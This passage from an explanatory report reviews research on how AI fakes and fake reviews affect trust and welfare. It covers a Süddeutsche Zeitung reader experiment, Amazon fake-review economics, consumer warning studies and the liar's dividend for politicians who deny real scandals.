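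Oddly, the gap in subscriptions kept growing long after browsing had returned to normal, from 0.4 points after two months to 0.7 after three and 1.2 after five. Perhaps people whose opinion of SZ improved in March didn't act on it until they next considered cancelling. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked subscribers why they stayed.

Other explanations for the extra visits fit less well. The AI quiz was much harder than the control quiz, but that probably doesn't explain the visits, because people in the control group who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. The AI group also visited SZ more than people who had taken no quiz. The AI group didn't simply become curious about AI either, since they read no more articles about it than the control group did.

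On average, the AI quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for a subscription. Price reports a 3.5% increase in that amount among readers who struggled most with the quiz, along with 4% more visits and no loss of trust in SZ. In the 2026 analysis, readers who found the quiz hard made 2.6% more visits over five days, and the others made about 0.5% more. Campante and colleagues caution that they did not assign difficulty at random. Their plan for the experiment, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), included a comparison of readers by quiz score but did not predict which group would respond more.

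### How demand can rise while trust falls

In the model that Campante and colleagues use to explain the result, readers want accurate information, and every outlet gives them a noisy signal of the truth. The noisier the signal, the less readers want the outlet. AI adds the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet's signal. A trustworthy outlet can remove a share α of the added noise, for example by verifying pictures before printing them, so its own noise rises by only (1 − α)Δ.

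Suppose a reader relies on a newspaper with a noise variance of 1 and a social media feed with a noise variance of 4. She weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance, the standard statistical rule for combining independent signals. AI then adds 2 units of noise.

| | Newspaper's noise | Feed's noise | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper absorbs nothing | 3 | 6 | 67% |
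| Newspaper absorbs half | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Newspaper absorbs 90% | 1.2 | 6 | 83% |

AI makes the newspaper noisier in every case, so the reader is right to trust it less. But if the newspaper filters out 90% of the new noise, she relies on it more, because the feed has deteriorated much more. With these numbers, the newspaper has to filter out more than three quarters of the new noise before she relies on it more. The threshold is this high because the same amount of noise does proportionally more damage to a clean source than to a noisy one. Campante and colleagues therefore expect demand to grow only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

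In the last row of the table, the reader knows less than she did before AI, even though the newspaper gains. The combined precision of her two sources falls from 1.25 to 1.0, where a source's precision is the inverse of its noise. Higher demand for a newspaper is therefore not evidence that its readers are better off.

Campante and colleagues extend the model by letting outlets set their own prices and choose how much noise to absorb, at a rising cost. More misinformation then generally leads outlets to invest more in being trustworthy, and those that are already good invest the most. They can charge readers more for better checking and still sell more, while less trustworthy outlets have to charge less.

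### Why the market didn't unravel

In Akerlof's market for used cars, buyers can't tell one seller from another, so suspicion lowers the price for all sellers and the best ones leave. SZ's readers couldn't tell real pictures from AI ones, but they clearly distinguished between outlets, rating SZ 2.91 out of 3 and X 0.25. When people can judge the source, doubt about individual items can lead them to switch sources instead of leaving the market.

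This protection depends on readers already knowing the outlet. A new website could check its pictures as carefully as SZ does, but readers who have never heard of it can't know that and may treat it like the rest of their feed, so the lemons argument still applies to it.

The experiment also tested only part of the theory. In Akerlof's model, the market collapses when honest sellers leave, and a quiz at one newspaper can't affect how many news producers enter or leave. The experiment does show that the first step of the collapse, in which suspicious buyers pay less, did not occur among these readers.

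In the model, AI makes SZ noisier, so readers should trust it less, but in the experiment both groups read the same newspaper. The AI group's lower trust was therefore an improvement only if readers had previously overrated SZ's ability to keep out fakes. If the control group's trust was accurate, the AI group's lower trust was a small mistake.

### Whose demand rose

About 94% of the participants already subscribed to SZ, and nearly half were 60 or older. The cancellation result necessarily covers only existing subscribers. Campante and colleagues planned to compare subscribers with non-subscribers, but only 1,004 non-subscribers took part, and the slides include no separate result for them.

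Most of the extra visits came from SZ's most frequent readers. The most active quarter averaged 11.5 visits a day and made 0.26 more a day after the AI quiz, which works out to about three quarters of the total increase over five days. The least active quarter visited about once every three days and made almost no extra visits, although the quiz had raised their concern about misinformation just as much.

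The data can't establish whether light readers respond to alarm. The estimate for them is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in visits to a rise of about 20%, so they may have increased their reading by the same percentage as heavy readers. Even that increase would be small, since 2.5% more visits for someone who visits once every three days is one extra visit in nearly four months.

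Readers with little previous interest in politics also seem to have responded more than those who followed it closely (3.4% more visits, against about 1%), though the difference could be due to chance. The less political readers spent much of their extra attention on political and economic news, while visits to sports articles did not change. This suggests that worried readers were using the newspaper to find out what was happening, not just to pass the time.

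Visits don't show whether readers believed what they read. If a reader who believes 90% of the true reports she sees in SZ starts reading 2.5% more of them, she ends up with more true beliefs as long as she still accepts more than about 88%. A fall in belief as small as the fall in trust would leave her well above that. But trust in an outlet is only a rough guide to belief in its reports, and nobody asked participants whether any particular SZ report was true.

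The researchers could also track people only on SZ's own pages. Extra visits may have replaced visits to other reliable outlets. Among the 6,000 people whose browsing they followed, trust in ARD and ZDF fell by 0.042, about twice as much as trust in SZ, so some of SZ's gain could have come at the public broadcasters' expense. The same readers may also have dismissed genuine videos on social media that week, which SZ's records would not show.

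SZ promotes itself with the line "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." A newspaper can earn money by frightening its readers about fakes, and it loses nothing if they then reject true information elsewhere.

### A follow-up and a larger trial

In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different, much smaller sample of 1,683 people. The AI quiz had no effect on concern about misinformation (−0.017 standard deviations, p = 0.767) or on trust in any outlet. They present this as a longer-run result, which suggests the alarm had worn off within a year.

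The small sample doesn't fully explain the lack of an effect. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out an increase larger than about a third of the original one. The result for trust in SZ is harder to interpret because almost everyone gave the newspaper the highest possible score (the average was 2.997 out of 3), so there was hardly any variation for the quiz to affect. The survey covered different people, so it can't show that the original participants calmed down.

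Campante and colleagues (2025) describe a second experiment in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. They raised the planned sample from about 100,000 subscribers to about 150,000, in three groups of 50,000. Between 26 September and 1 October 2025, one group received an email with a link to an article on how to spot deepfake videos. Readers judged videos in a quiz, and after each question the article explained what to look for. Another group received a link to an ordinary SZ story, to account for the effect of getting an email at all, and the last group received nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither the registry nor the July 2026 slides give results.

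The new trial is closer to the lessons that improved discernment in survey experiments, because it gives readers a skill as well as a reason to worry. It should also be informative about money, because its groups are about sixteen times as large as those in the first experiment, so it can measure a difference in cancellations about four times as precisely. But many people ignore emails. If one in ten opened the article, an effect of 1.2 points on them would average 0.12 points across the whole group, which is about the size of the expected statistical error.

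Its main outcomes are again browsing and subscriptions, and all its participants already subscribe to SZ. So even good results won't show whether readers learned to recognise deepfakes or what happens to people who have no newspaper they trust.

### People without a newspaper they trust

No comparable field experiment seems to exist for people without a trusted outlet, but surveys give some idea of how many such people there are. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports a survey in dozens of countries on where people would go to check important online news they suspected was false. The most common answer was a news source they trust, but only 38% gave it. The share rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for traditional news through a search engine or social media. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, 14% would check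 on social media and 9% would ask an AI chatbot. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how often people check.

Another 13% didn't know where they would go. The figure was 29% among people who couldn't place themselves politically, who make up a fifth of the sample and gave nearly half of all the "don't know" answers. They were much less likely to name the most popular places to check, such as news outlets and official sources, though the gap was smaller for asking someone they know, looking on social media and reading other users' comments. People with little formal education also named fewer places to check, and more of them named none. For people who don't know where to check, alarm about fakes creates doubt they can't easily resolve.

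In the survey, people who trust news in general were also more likely to go to a news outlet to check something. About half of the respondents in Denmark, Finland and Sweden said they would do so, and fewer in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. If warnings about fakes reduce general trust in news by enough, they could weaken the habit of turning to news outlets, which helped SZ.

Research outside SZ is mixed on which news sources people turn to when they worry about misinformation. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes two experiments in which news stories about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media, which may be why print gained trust there while SZ lost a little after a quiz that blamed nobody. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, suggests that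 perceiving misinformation in mainstream news can reduce trust in it, and cites earlier work in which people who grew more skeptical of news outlets turned to alternative channels. Alarm could therefore drive readers away from newspapers like SZ if they think established outlets publish falsehoods too.

The direction of the effect may therefore differ between countries. Trust in news is much lower in the United States than in Germany, so fewer Americans may have a trusted outlet to turn to. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, which tested British adults in general rather than one outlet's readers, demand barely changed.

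The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) summarises a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. It gives little sign that alarm about fakes is sending large numbers of people to trusted newspapers, which might show up in how they get and pay for news. Overall trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest level since 2015, while trust in most individual news brands has held up. According to iMEdD Lab (2026), the survey's researchers think worry about the information environment is a likelier cause of the fall than lost faith in particular brands. These findings on trust resemble the pattern at SZ.

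But the share of people who pay for online news has stayed at 17% in the 20 countries with long-running data, and social media and video platforms have overtaken news organisations' own sites and apps as a source of news. Other factors, such as prices and the appeal of video, also affect these figures and could hide a modest shift towards trusted newspapers. An effect the size of SZ's, which kept about one more subscriber in a hundred for five months, would be too small to show up in these figures.

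## What fake reviews and mistrust of reviews cost shoppers

Online reviews let researchers measure what people lose by dismissing true information, which a newspaper's records of subscriber visits can't show. Sellers recruit fake reviewers in places where researchers can watch them, so researchers can identify products with inflated ratings. Economists can also use what people will pay for a better product to estimate, in dollars, what a worse choice costs.

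### Watching sellers buy reviews

Much of the trade in fake Amazon reviews runs through private Facebook groups. Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, counted about 23 active groups a week. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 seller posts a day. A seller posts a picture of a product and offers it free in return for praise. The reviewer buys it on Amazon, which earns the review a "verified purchase" mark, and gives it five stars. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes with an extra $5 to $10. Many reviewers never test the product or even open the box.

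Research assistants working for Gandhi and colleagues joined the groups and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers sought fake reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked the prices, ratings, reviews and search positions of these products and their closest rivals. A quirk of Amazon's site revealed the remaining stock of any product with fewer than 1,000 units left, so they measured sales by checking every two days how far stock had fallen.

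They also estimated how many of each product's reviews were fake by looking for people who had given five stars to several manipulated products. These people wrote an average of 47% of the five-star reviews of products in the Facebook sample, but 0.6% of the reviews of honest products. Without the fakes, the manipulated products' ratings would have been 0.7 stars lower on average.

On Amazon, the sellers who buy fake reviews mostly sell poor products, contrary to some theories in which fake reviews help shoppers because the best sellers buy the most of them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products after their sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Ratings fell and one-star reviews rose, as you'd expect if genuine customers were disappointed. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a genuine reviewer has a 41% chance of being fully satisfied with a typical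 manipulator's product, compared with 64% for an honest seller's product.

The costs help explain this. A fake review costs the seller one unit of the product plus about a quarter of its price in commission, tax and fees. In simulations, most sellers who bought fake reviews earned back the cost of their first one within a few quarters. About half of the honest products would not have earned it back even after two years, because they already had more and better genuine reviews.

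### What shoppers believe about fake reviews

Mistrust is harder to observe than fake reviews, so Gandhi and colleagues surveyed shoppers in July 2023. Of the 711 people who started, the 401 who passed comprehension and attention checks guessed on average that sellers had bought fake reviews for 31% of Amazon products (the median guess was 26%). The share in the researchers' data was 19%, but that data covers known manipulators and related products, so the share across the whole site could differ.

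Each participant then saw ten product pages, about a third of them from manipulators, and used a slider to estimate the chance that the seller had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42% for manipulators and 39% for honest sellers, so shoppers were fairly aware of the problem but could barely tell which sellers were responsible. Reading the reviews didn't help. In a follow-up survey, 100 people could open a sample of each product's reviews, and they did so 86% of the time. After reading, they put the chance at 35.2% for manipulators and 34.8% for honest products.

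Participants were most suspicious of products with high ratings. Among products with few reviews, they put the chance of manipulation at about 31% for the lowest ratings and 49% for the highest. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, which would have been a better clue. The typical manipulator had 77 reviews, while its typical close rival had 274. According to *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of a later version of the work, a large number of reviews is one of the best signs that a rating is credible.

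Shoppers also misjudged the share of a manipulator's reviews that are fake, guessing 38% when the researchers estimated 47%. This error partly offsets their overestimate of how many products are manipulated. If every product had the same number of reviews, the shoppers' guesses would imply that about 12% of all reviews are fake, compared with about 9% under the researchers' estimates.

The survey's payment scheme gave participants no incentive to report what they believed. Someone who put the chance that a seller had bought reviews at *x*% received *x* cents if the seller had and 100 − *x* cents if not. A person who believed the chance was 40% could expect 52 cents for an honest answer but 60 cents for answering zero. Few participants seem to have exploited this, since typical answers were near 40%, but the results are best treated as ordinary survey answers.

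### From a rating to a purchase

The next step is to work out what a suspicious shopper should make of a rating. Let *q* be a product's true quality, meaning the share of genuine reviewers who would rate it positively, and let *R* be the share of positive reviews it displays. Let *p* be the chance, in the shopper's mind, that a seller with this rating bought fake reviews, and let *m* be the quality she would expect if she knew that it had. In the model that Gandhi and colleagues use, she expects a quality of

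*R* − *p* × (*R* − *m*).

The shopper starts from the rating, which is accurate if the seller is honest. She then subtracts the amount that fake reviews would add to it, multiplied by the chance that the seller bought any.

To find *m*, suppose a share θ of a manipulator's reviews are fake. The product displays a positive share of θ + (1 − θ)*q*, so a shopper who sees *R* can calculate *q* = (*R* − θ) / (1 − θ). The full model also accounts for the number of reviews, because three good reviews are weaker evidence than three hundred.

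The average honest product displays 64% positive reviews, which is its true quality. The average manipulator's true quality is 41%, but half of its reviews are fake, so it displays about 70%. A shopper thinks each product has a 40% chance of having bought reviews and, like the people in the survey, assumes that θ, the fake share of a manipulator's reviews, is 38%. If the honest product had bought fakes, its quality would be (64 − 38) / 62, or 42%. She therefore expects the honest product's quality to be 64 − 0.4 × (64 − 42), or 55%.

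| | True quality | Positive reviews displayed | Quality a suspicious shopper expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest product | 64% | 64% | 55% |
| Manipulator | 41% | 70% | 63% |
| Manipulator, fakes removed | 41% | 41% | 27% |

Her suspicion lowers her opinion of both products but doesn't change their order, so the one with fake reviews still looks better. If Amazon removed the fakes and she stayed just as suspicious, she would correctly pick the honest product. The only mistake her suspicion might still cause is buying neither, because 55% is less tempting than 64%.

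Gandhi and colleagues then estimated how expected quality affects sales, using weekly data on products that appeared together in Amazon searches. In their demand model, a shopper's benefit from a product is

β × expected quality − α × price,

plus terms for its search position, its age, the season, its other qualities and her personal taste. She buys whichever product offers the most, or buys nothing. For a typical product, a price rise of 10% cuts sales by about 14%, and a rise of 10% in expected quality increases them by about 15%.

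Shoppers choose products by expected quality but get the true quality. The researchers measure welfare as the benefit a shopper expected minus her disappointment, which is β times the difference between expected and true quality.

### The cost of each mistake

Using these pieces, Gandhi and colleagues simulated the same market with and without fake reviews, and with and without shoppers being suspicious of reviews. They did this once with fixed prices and once with each seller choosing its best price given its rivals' prices. The simulation runs week by week because a product that sells less slips down the search results and collects fewer genuine reviews. The table shows the change in consumer welfare relative to a market with no fakes and full trust, as reported in their December 2024 draft.

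| | Prices fixed | Prices adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation alone (fakes exist, shoppers trust ratings) | −0.73% | −0.79% |
| Mistrust alone (no fakes, shoppers still suspicious) | −0.04% | +0.15% |
| Both | −0.78% | −0.68% |

Fake reviews do nearly all the damage. Mistrust by itself barely hurts shoppers at fixed prices, and it leaves them slightly better off once sellers respond. When fakes are present, suspicion makes shoppers' losses slightly larger at fixed prices (0.78% instead of 0.73%) but smaller when prices can change (0.68% instead of 0.79%). Any protection suspicion gives shoppers in this market therefore comes from lower prices rather than from avoiding bad products.

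The draft gives two figures for the average loss per shopper, $0.24 and $0.15. The smaller one fits the table, since the researchers equate a loss of 0.73% with $0.16, which makes a loss of 0.68% about $0.15. When they assumed that lower sales don't reduce the number of genuine reviews, the total loss rose to 0.89%, but mistrust alone still produced a gain of 0.13%.

### Why suspicious shoppers lose so little

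With prices fixed, mistrust caused about 150,000 wrong choices in the simulation, for a total loss of about $67,000, or roughly 45 cents per mistake. Suspicion lowers every product's expected quality without making a bad product look better than a good one. A shopper who chooses wrongly because of it usually ends up with her second choice, which is nearly as good, whereas misinformation can make the worst product look like the best.

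Distrust of ratings can leave shoppers better off by increasing price competition. Suppose two blenders each cost $10 to make, and shoppers who knew their quality would value one at $30 and the other at $24. When shoppers trust ratings, the maker of the worse blender can't go below $10, so the better one sells for just under $16 and shoppers gain about $14. When nobody believes ratings, both blenders seem worth the average, $27, so neither maker can charge more than the other and the price falls to $10. Half of the shoppers get the worse blender, but the average gain across all shoppers is $17.

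That gain comes at the expense of the better maker, which used to earn $6 on each blender and now earns nothing. The total value created by a sale has also dropped, from $20 to $17. Real markets are much less extreme. In the simulation, mistrust alone lowered the average price of honest products by about 0.1% and that of the manipulators' products by 0.3%.

Gandhi and colleagues explain the price cuts in the same way, arguing that products stand out less when shoppers doubt ratings. This is plausible for products with few reviews, because suspicious shoppers can largely ignore their ratings, but less convincing for products with hundreds. The researchers' own results show that mistrust lowers opinions of products with mediocre ratings the most, so the best products should stand out at least as clearly as before. Price cuts on these products probably have more to do with shoppers' greater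 willingness to buy nothing.

The estimated benefit of mistrust has also shrunk with each version of the work. In Gandhi and Hollenbeck's preliminary figures from November 2023, mistrust alone raised consumer welfare by about 0.4%. In the 2024 draft, the gain was 0.15%, while the estimated harm from misinformation barely changed (from about 0.75% to 0.79%). In the August 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that price competition "largely" offsets the harm that mistrust does to consumers, which suggests a small net loss. It is therefore safer to say that mistrust does these shoppers little harm than to say that it helps them.

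### What sellers and Amazon lose

Consumer welfare leaves out the sellers. The 2024 draft also reports their profits, and the table below gives the change from a market with no fakes and full trust, in millions of dollars, when prices adjust. (The figures are rounded, so the sums can be off by 0.01.)

| | Misinformation alone | Mistrust alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | −1.26 | +0.24 | −1.08 |
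| Honest sellers | −2.76 | −1.51 | −4.27 |
| Manipulators | +4.08 | −0.48 | +3.74 |
| Sum | +0.07 | −1.74 | −1.60 |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.13 | −0.33 | −0.18 |

If a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, mistrust does more harm here than misinformation. Fake reviews mostly move money from shoppers and honest sellers to manipulators, and the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Mistrust moves much less money, but it lowers the number of products sold by about 1.7%, and many of the lost sales would have left both buyer and seller better off.

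Few people would want to count a cheat's profits as a benefit to society. If those profits are left out, misinformation costs shoppers and honest sellers about $4.0 million and mistrust costs them about $1.3 million. The profit figures don't appear to subtract what manipulators paid for their reviews, and doing so would make misinformation look worse. Comparing the two harms therefore depends on a moral choice about whose gains matter, even in a market where researchers can estimate everyone's losses.

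Honest sellers lose from both fake reviews and mistrust of reviews. UCLA Anderson Review describes mistrust as the bigger problem for them, but the 2024 figures show the reverse. It also reports that, in the newer version of the paper, manipulators sell 27.2% more units because of fake reviews and honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer, compared with 25.4% and 4.1% in the 2024 draft.

The simulation can't show whether these losses would eventually drive honest sellers out, as Akerlof's argument predicts, because it keeps the set of products fixed. When Gandhi and colleagues simulated removing the manipulators' products, shoppers were worse off. Even a poor product with an inflated rating puts some pressure on its competitors' prices, and without the manipulators, honest sellers raised theirs by 1.5%. That increase hurt shoppers more than the improvement in average quality helped them.

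In the text of their 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues wrote that fake reviews raise sales revenue by 0.35% and that Amazon, which takes a share of that revenue, would lose slightly by eliminating them. But the draft's simulation results show Amazon's revenue about 1% lower with fake reviews and mistrust than with neither. In the 2025 version, they instead conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

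Amazon still has poor incentives to remove fake reviews. The 2024 results imply that removing them quietly, while shoppers remain suspicious, would cut its revenue by a further 0.8%. Shoppers would be best off in that case, with accurate ratings and slightly lower prices. Amazon would gain only if shoppers learned that the fakes were gone, and then by about 1%. The researchers therefore think its most profitable policy is to advertise strict enforcement and remove just enough fakes to be believed.

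Two things have changed since the Facebook data was collected in 2019 and 2020. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission introduced rules against buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Amazon also now summarises reviews with AI, and a working paper, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argues that these summaries lean towards the opinions in fake reviews. If so, shoppers who read only the summary will be more exposed to fakes than those in the simulation.

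### A shop with a warning banner

An experiment can show what fake reviews make people choose without relying on a simulation's assumptions. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 10,000 British adults visited an imitation of Amazon and chose from five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Some of them received the product they chose, so they had a reason to choose well. The consumer organisation Which? had tested all the products and rated one in each category a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the others in between, but participants didn't see these ratings.

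In the control group, which saw only honest reviews, about one in ten people chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating that product's star rating to 4.8 raised the share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more. Clumsy fake reviews raised the share about as much as careful ones. One version of the product's page included two reviews of a face cream and others whose writers admitted that the seller had offered them money.

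To put a dollar value on these choices, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people full information about the products and asked what they would pay for each. On that basis, fake ratings and reviews together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. The loss was 8 cents for people who don't trust reviews and 13 cents for those who do. Frequent online shoppers lost more than occasional ones, so experience doesn't seem to teach people to spot fakes.

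As a share of spending, the 12 cents is far larger than the simulated loss on Amazon, where $0.15 is less than 1% of a typical purchase. Much of the gap is due to the experiment's design. Every participant who saw fakes saw them on one product in five, always one that Which? tells people to avoid. In the Amazon data, manipulators made only about 13% of sales without fakes, and their products were worse on average than those of honest sellers but not always bad.

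Another group saw a banner at the top of the page warning that some reviews might be fake and giving tips, such as not relying on star ratings alone. The banner reduced the share choosing the Don't Buy product by 23% and the loss from fakes by 44%, even though the shop had endorsed that product. Participants who saw it relied less on star ratings and more on brands. The benefit was similar across income and education levels.

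These results look better than those of most deepfake warnings, but the experiment could hardly have detected harm from mistrust. Participants had to choose one of the five products, so the warning couldn't make them give up on a good purchase. Prices were equal and fixed, so mistrust couldn't lower them. And no group saw the banner in a shop with only honest reviews, where a needless warning would do harm.

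The warning moved some shoppers from the Don't Buy product to mediocre ones, but the share choosing the Best Buy stayed the same. Shoppers may have learned which kind of signal to discount but not how to find quality. Random switching could also explain the result. Roughly five in a hundred shoppers switched, so if they had picked at random among the other four products, the Best Buy would have gained only about one percentage point, too little for the experiment to detect.

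### Knowing how many people lie

If mistrust comes from wrong beliefs about how common fakes are, telling people the true figure should help. In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026) tested this with a game in which half of 200 envelopes contained $5 and the rest were empty. Senders with an empty envelope could label it truthfully or write that it contained $5, and they earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Of these senders, 57% lied.

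Receivers named the lowest price at which they would sell an envelope labelled "This envelope contains $5". If a share β of senders lie about empty envelopes, an envelope with that label has a 1 / (1 + β) chance of being full. When β is 57%, that chance is 64%, so the envelope is worth about $3.18 on average. The receivers later priced a lottery ticket with the same 64% chance of winning $5. Any difference between a person's two prices measures the error caused by having to judge whether the sender had lied.

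As a group, the 365 receivers were accurate. On average, they guessed that 56% of senders had lied, and priced the envelope at $3.16 and the lottery ticket at $3.13. But individual receivers often made sizeable errors, some giving too little weight to the risk of a lie and others too much.

Some receivers learned the exact share of liars. Others got a slider that showed, for any guess about that share, the chance that the envelope was full, and a third group got both. None of these aids significantly reduced errors across the whole sample. In exploratory analyses, they helped men, people with more education and people who did well on a test of careful reasoning, but not others.

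One result counts against simply publishing the base rate. Receivers who learned the exact share of liars, without the slider, priced the envelope about 40 cents lower than those who learned nothing. The share was almost the same as what people already believed on average, so learning it shouldn't have changed their prices much. Perhaps they read "57% of senders lied" as a 57% chance that the envelope was empty, when the real chance was 36%. The group with both the number and the slider, which converts the share of liars into the chance of an empty envelope, showed no such drop. Knapp and Stelzeneder advise caution about this comparison, because the same group may also have priced the lottery ticket lower.

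The game shows why moderate errors cost little when there is a price. With random offers between $0 and $5, misjudging an envelope's value by *d* dollars costs a receiver *d*²/10 on average, so a $2 error costs 40 cents and a 50-cent error costs 2.5 cents. A receiver who wants the most money and thinks that 78% of senders lie values the envelope at $2.81 instead of $3.18, which costs her less than two cents on average. Someone who overestimates the number of fakes by that much usually makes the same choice as someone who knows the true number, and when she doesn't, the two options are almost equally good.

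### Books that readers think AI wrote

Books are more like news than blenders or envelopes are, because a buyer may still be unsure of a book's quality after reading it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) used a language model to score how strongly each of 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers alleged that AI had written the book.

Overall, 4.4% of these critical reviews did so. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and under 6% in each of the other seven categories. Gardening was second at 5.7%, with readers pointing to authors who didn't seem to exist and to AI-made pictures. Books about AI may attract more suspicion because their subject makes readers think of it, or because more of them really are AI-written, but Dibia had no reliable way to tell.

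Some reviewers gave evidence that a book was AI-generated, and for a few self-published books about AI, several reviewers did so independently. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviews that alleged AI authorship complained more about thin content and poor presentation than other critical reviews did, so the accusation may fairly warn buyers about quality even when it is wrong about who wrote the book. A false accusation still gives an honest author who wrote a dull book a worse reputation than the book deserves.

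Star ratings can hide these accusations. The book that drew the most had 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia deliberately chose low-rated reviews, so the share of all buyers who suspect AI must be much smaller. The study has no sales data, so it can't show whether an accusation loses an author any readers.

Work cited by Dibia suggests that suspicion has done little to protect human authors so far. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran AI detectors on 14,419 self-published novels and compared the results with Amazon sales. Books with a lot of detected AI text, none of which disclosed the use of AI, sold in large numbers and took top positions from books with no detected AI text. As far as this study shows, human authors are losing sales because readers buy AI books, not because readers have become too wary of books in general.

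### Where news differs from shopping

Amazon shoppers lose little from mistrust partly because prices fall, which can't happen with free news and videos. Suppose the two blenders were two free reports, worth 30 and 24 to someone who knows which is better. With trustworthy signals everyone reads the better one and gains 30. Without them, people choose at random and gain 27 on average. The loss of 3 was there for the blenders too, but lower prices more than made up for it. (Free outlets could compete in other ways, such as showing fewer advertisements, but nobody seems to have measured whether suspicion makes them do so.)

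A suspicious shopper's second choice is also nearly as good as her first. If she wrongly passes over one vacuum cleaner, another on the same page cleans almost as well, and if she buys nothing she keeps her money. Someone who dismisses a true report about an approaching flood has no such substitute, and might be left with a rumour or a guess. Even shoppers fall back on bad clues when they stop believing ratings. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they often favoured sponsored or expensive products, though neither sponsorship nor a high price is a good sign of quality.

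Shoppers in the model also discount every rating by the same rule, so the ranking of products mostly stays the same. People doubt news less evenly. In the experiments on political videos, Republicans and Democrats disagreed about which genuine recordings were real, and participants tended to reject surprising truths. Such uneven doubt can rank a false report above a true one, and in the simulation, misinformation harmed shoppers through reversals like this.

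A rating also pools many opinions. If a shopper thinks that a third of 300 reviews are fake, she can still learn a good deal from the other 200 and correct for the fake ones with the formula. Someone who doubts a video usually has only that one item to judge, so she can lower her confidence in it but has no other genuine items to average.

Fakes may raise the price of paid news, the closest thing to shopping, whereas honest sellers on Amazon cut their prices because shoppers couldn't tell them from manipulators. In the model by Campante and colleagues, a trusted newspaper can charge more as fakes become common, so its subscribers would pay more for news that is, at best, slightly less reliable than before.

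## Real recordings dismissed as fakes

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. In politics, someone who has said or done something embarrassing on camera can try to direct the public's suspicion at that one recording. A suspicious Amazon shopper, by contrast, discounts every rating by much the same rule, and nobody tells her which ratings to doubt.

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a survey of the technology's potential harms. Most of their examples involve someone believing a forgery, but the liar's dividend depends on people knowing that forgeries exist. Once the public has learned how convincing a fake video can be, a guilty person can plausibly dismiss a real one, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". The experiment in which a warning made viewers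 doubt a genuine clip of Mitt Romney supports the claim that awareness of fakes can make people distrust real video. It doesn't show that a politician can benefit from that distrust, because nobody in the experiment denied that the clip was real.

### Politicians who call a true scandal fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the second half in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The four politicians used, two Democrats and two Republicans, had all left politics, so the experiments couldn't influence a vote. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the scandal and others read a transcript of it.

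Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version, which Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty, encouraged general doubt about what anyone can believe, much like Bashar al-Assad's remark that "You can forge anything these days". The other, which they call oppositional rallying, blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

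The table shows how much each statement raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used video. "None" means no statistically significant change.

| | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text scandal, general doubt | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text scandal, blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video scandal, general doubt | none | none |
| Video scandal, blaming opponents | none | +0.14 |

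In the 2021 experiment, false denials reduced opposition to a politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Of the people who read about a scandal and saw no response, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either kind of false denial. A denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among voters from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among voters for the other party, who had no obvious wish to excuse the politician.

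Denials mostly failed against video. The exception in November 2022 could reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high, and it recruited participants through a different survey company. The wording also differed between text and video. People may find it easier to believe that a story is untrue than that someone went to the trouble of forging a video.

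The finding that claims of fakery work poorly against video is also the one most likely to be out of date, because the experiments ended before most people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. The claim that a clip is fake must sound more plausible now.

It is less clear whether people who forgave the politician had stopped believing the scandal. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Among people who saw no denial, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one, so the denial reduced belief in the true story by about a fifth. The other experiments used a vaguer question and found mixed or insignificant effects on belief. Some participants may simply have admired a politician who fought back.

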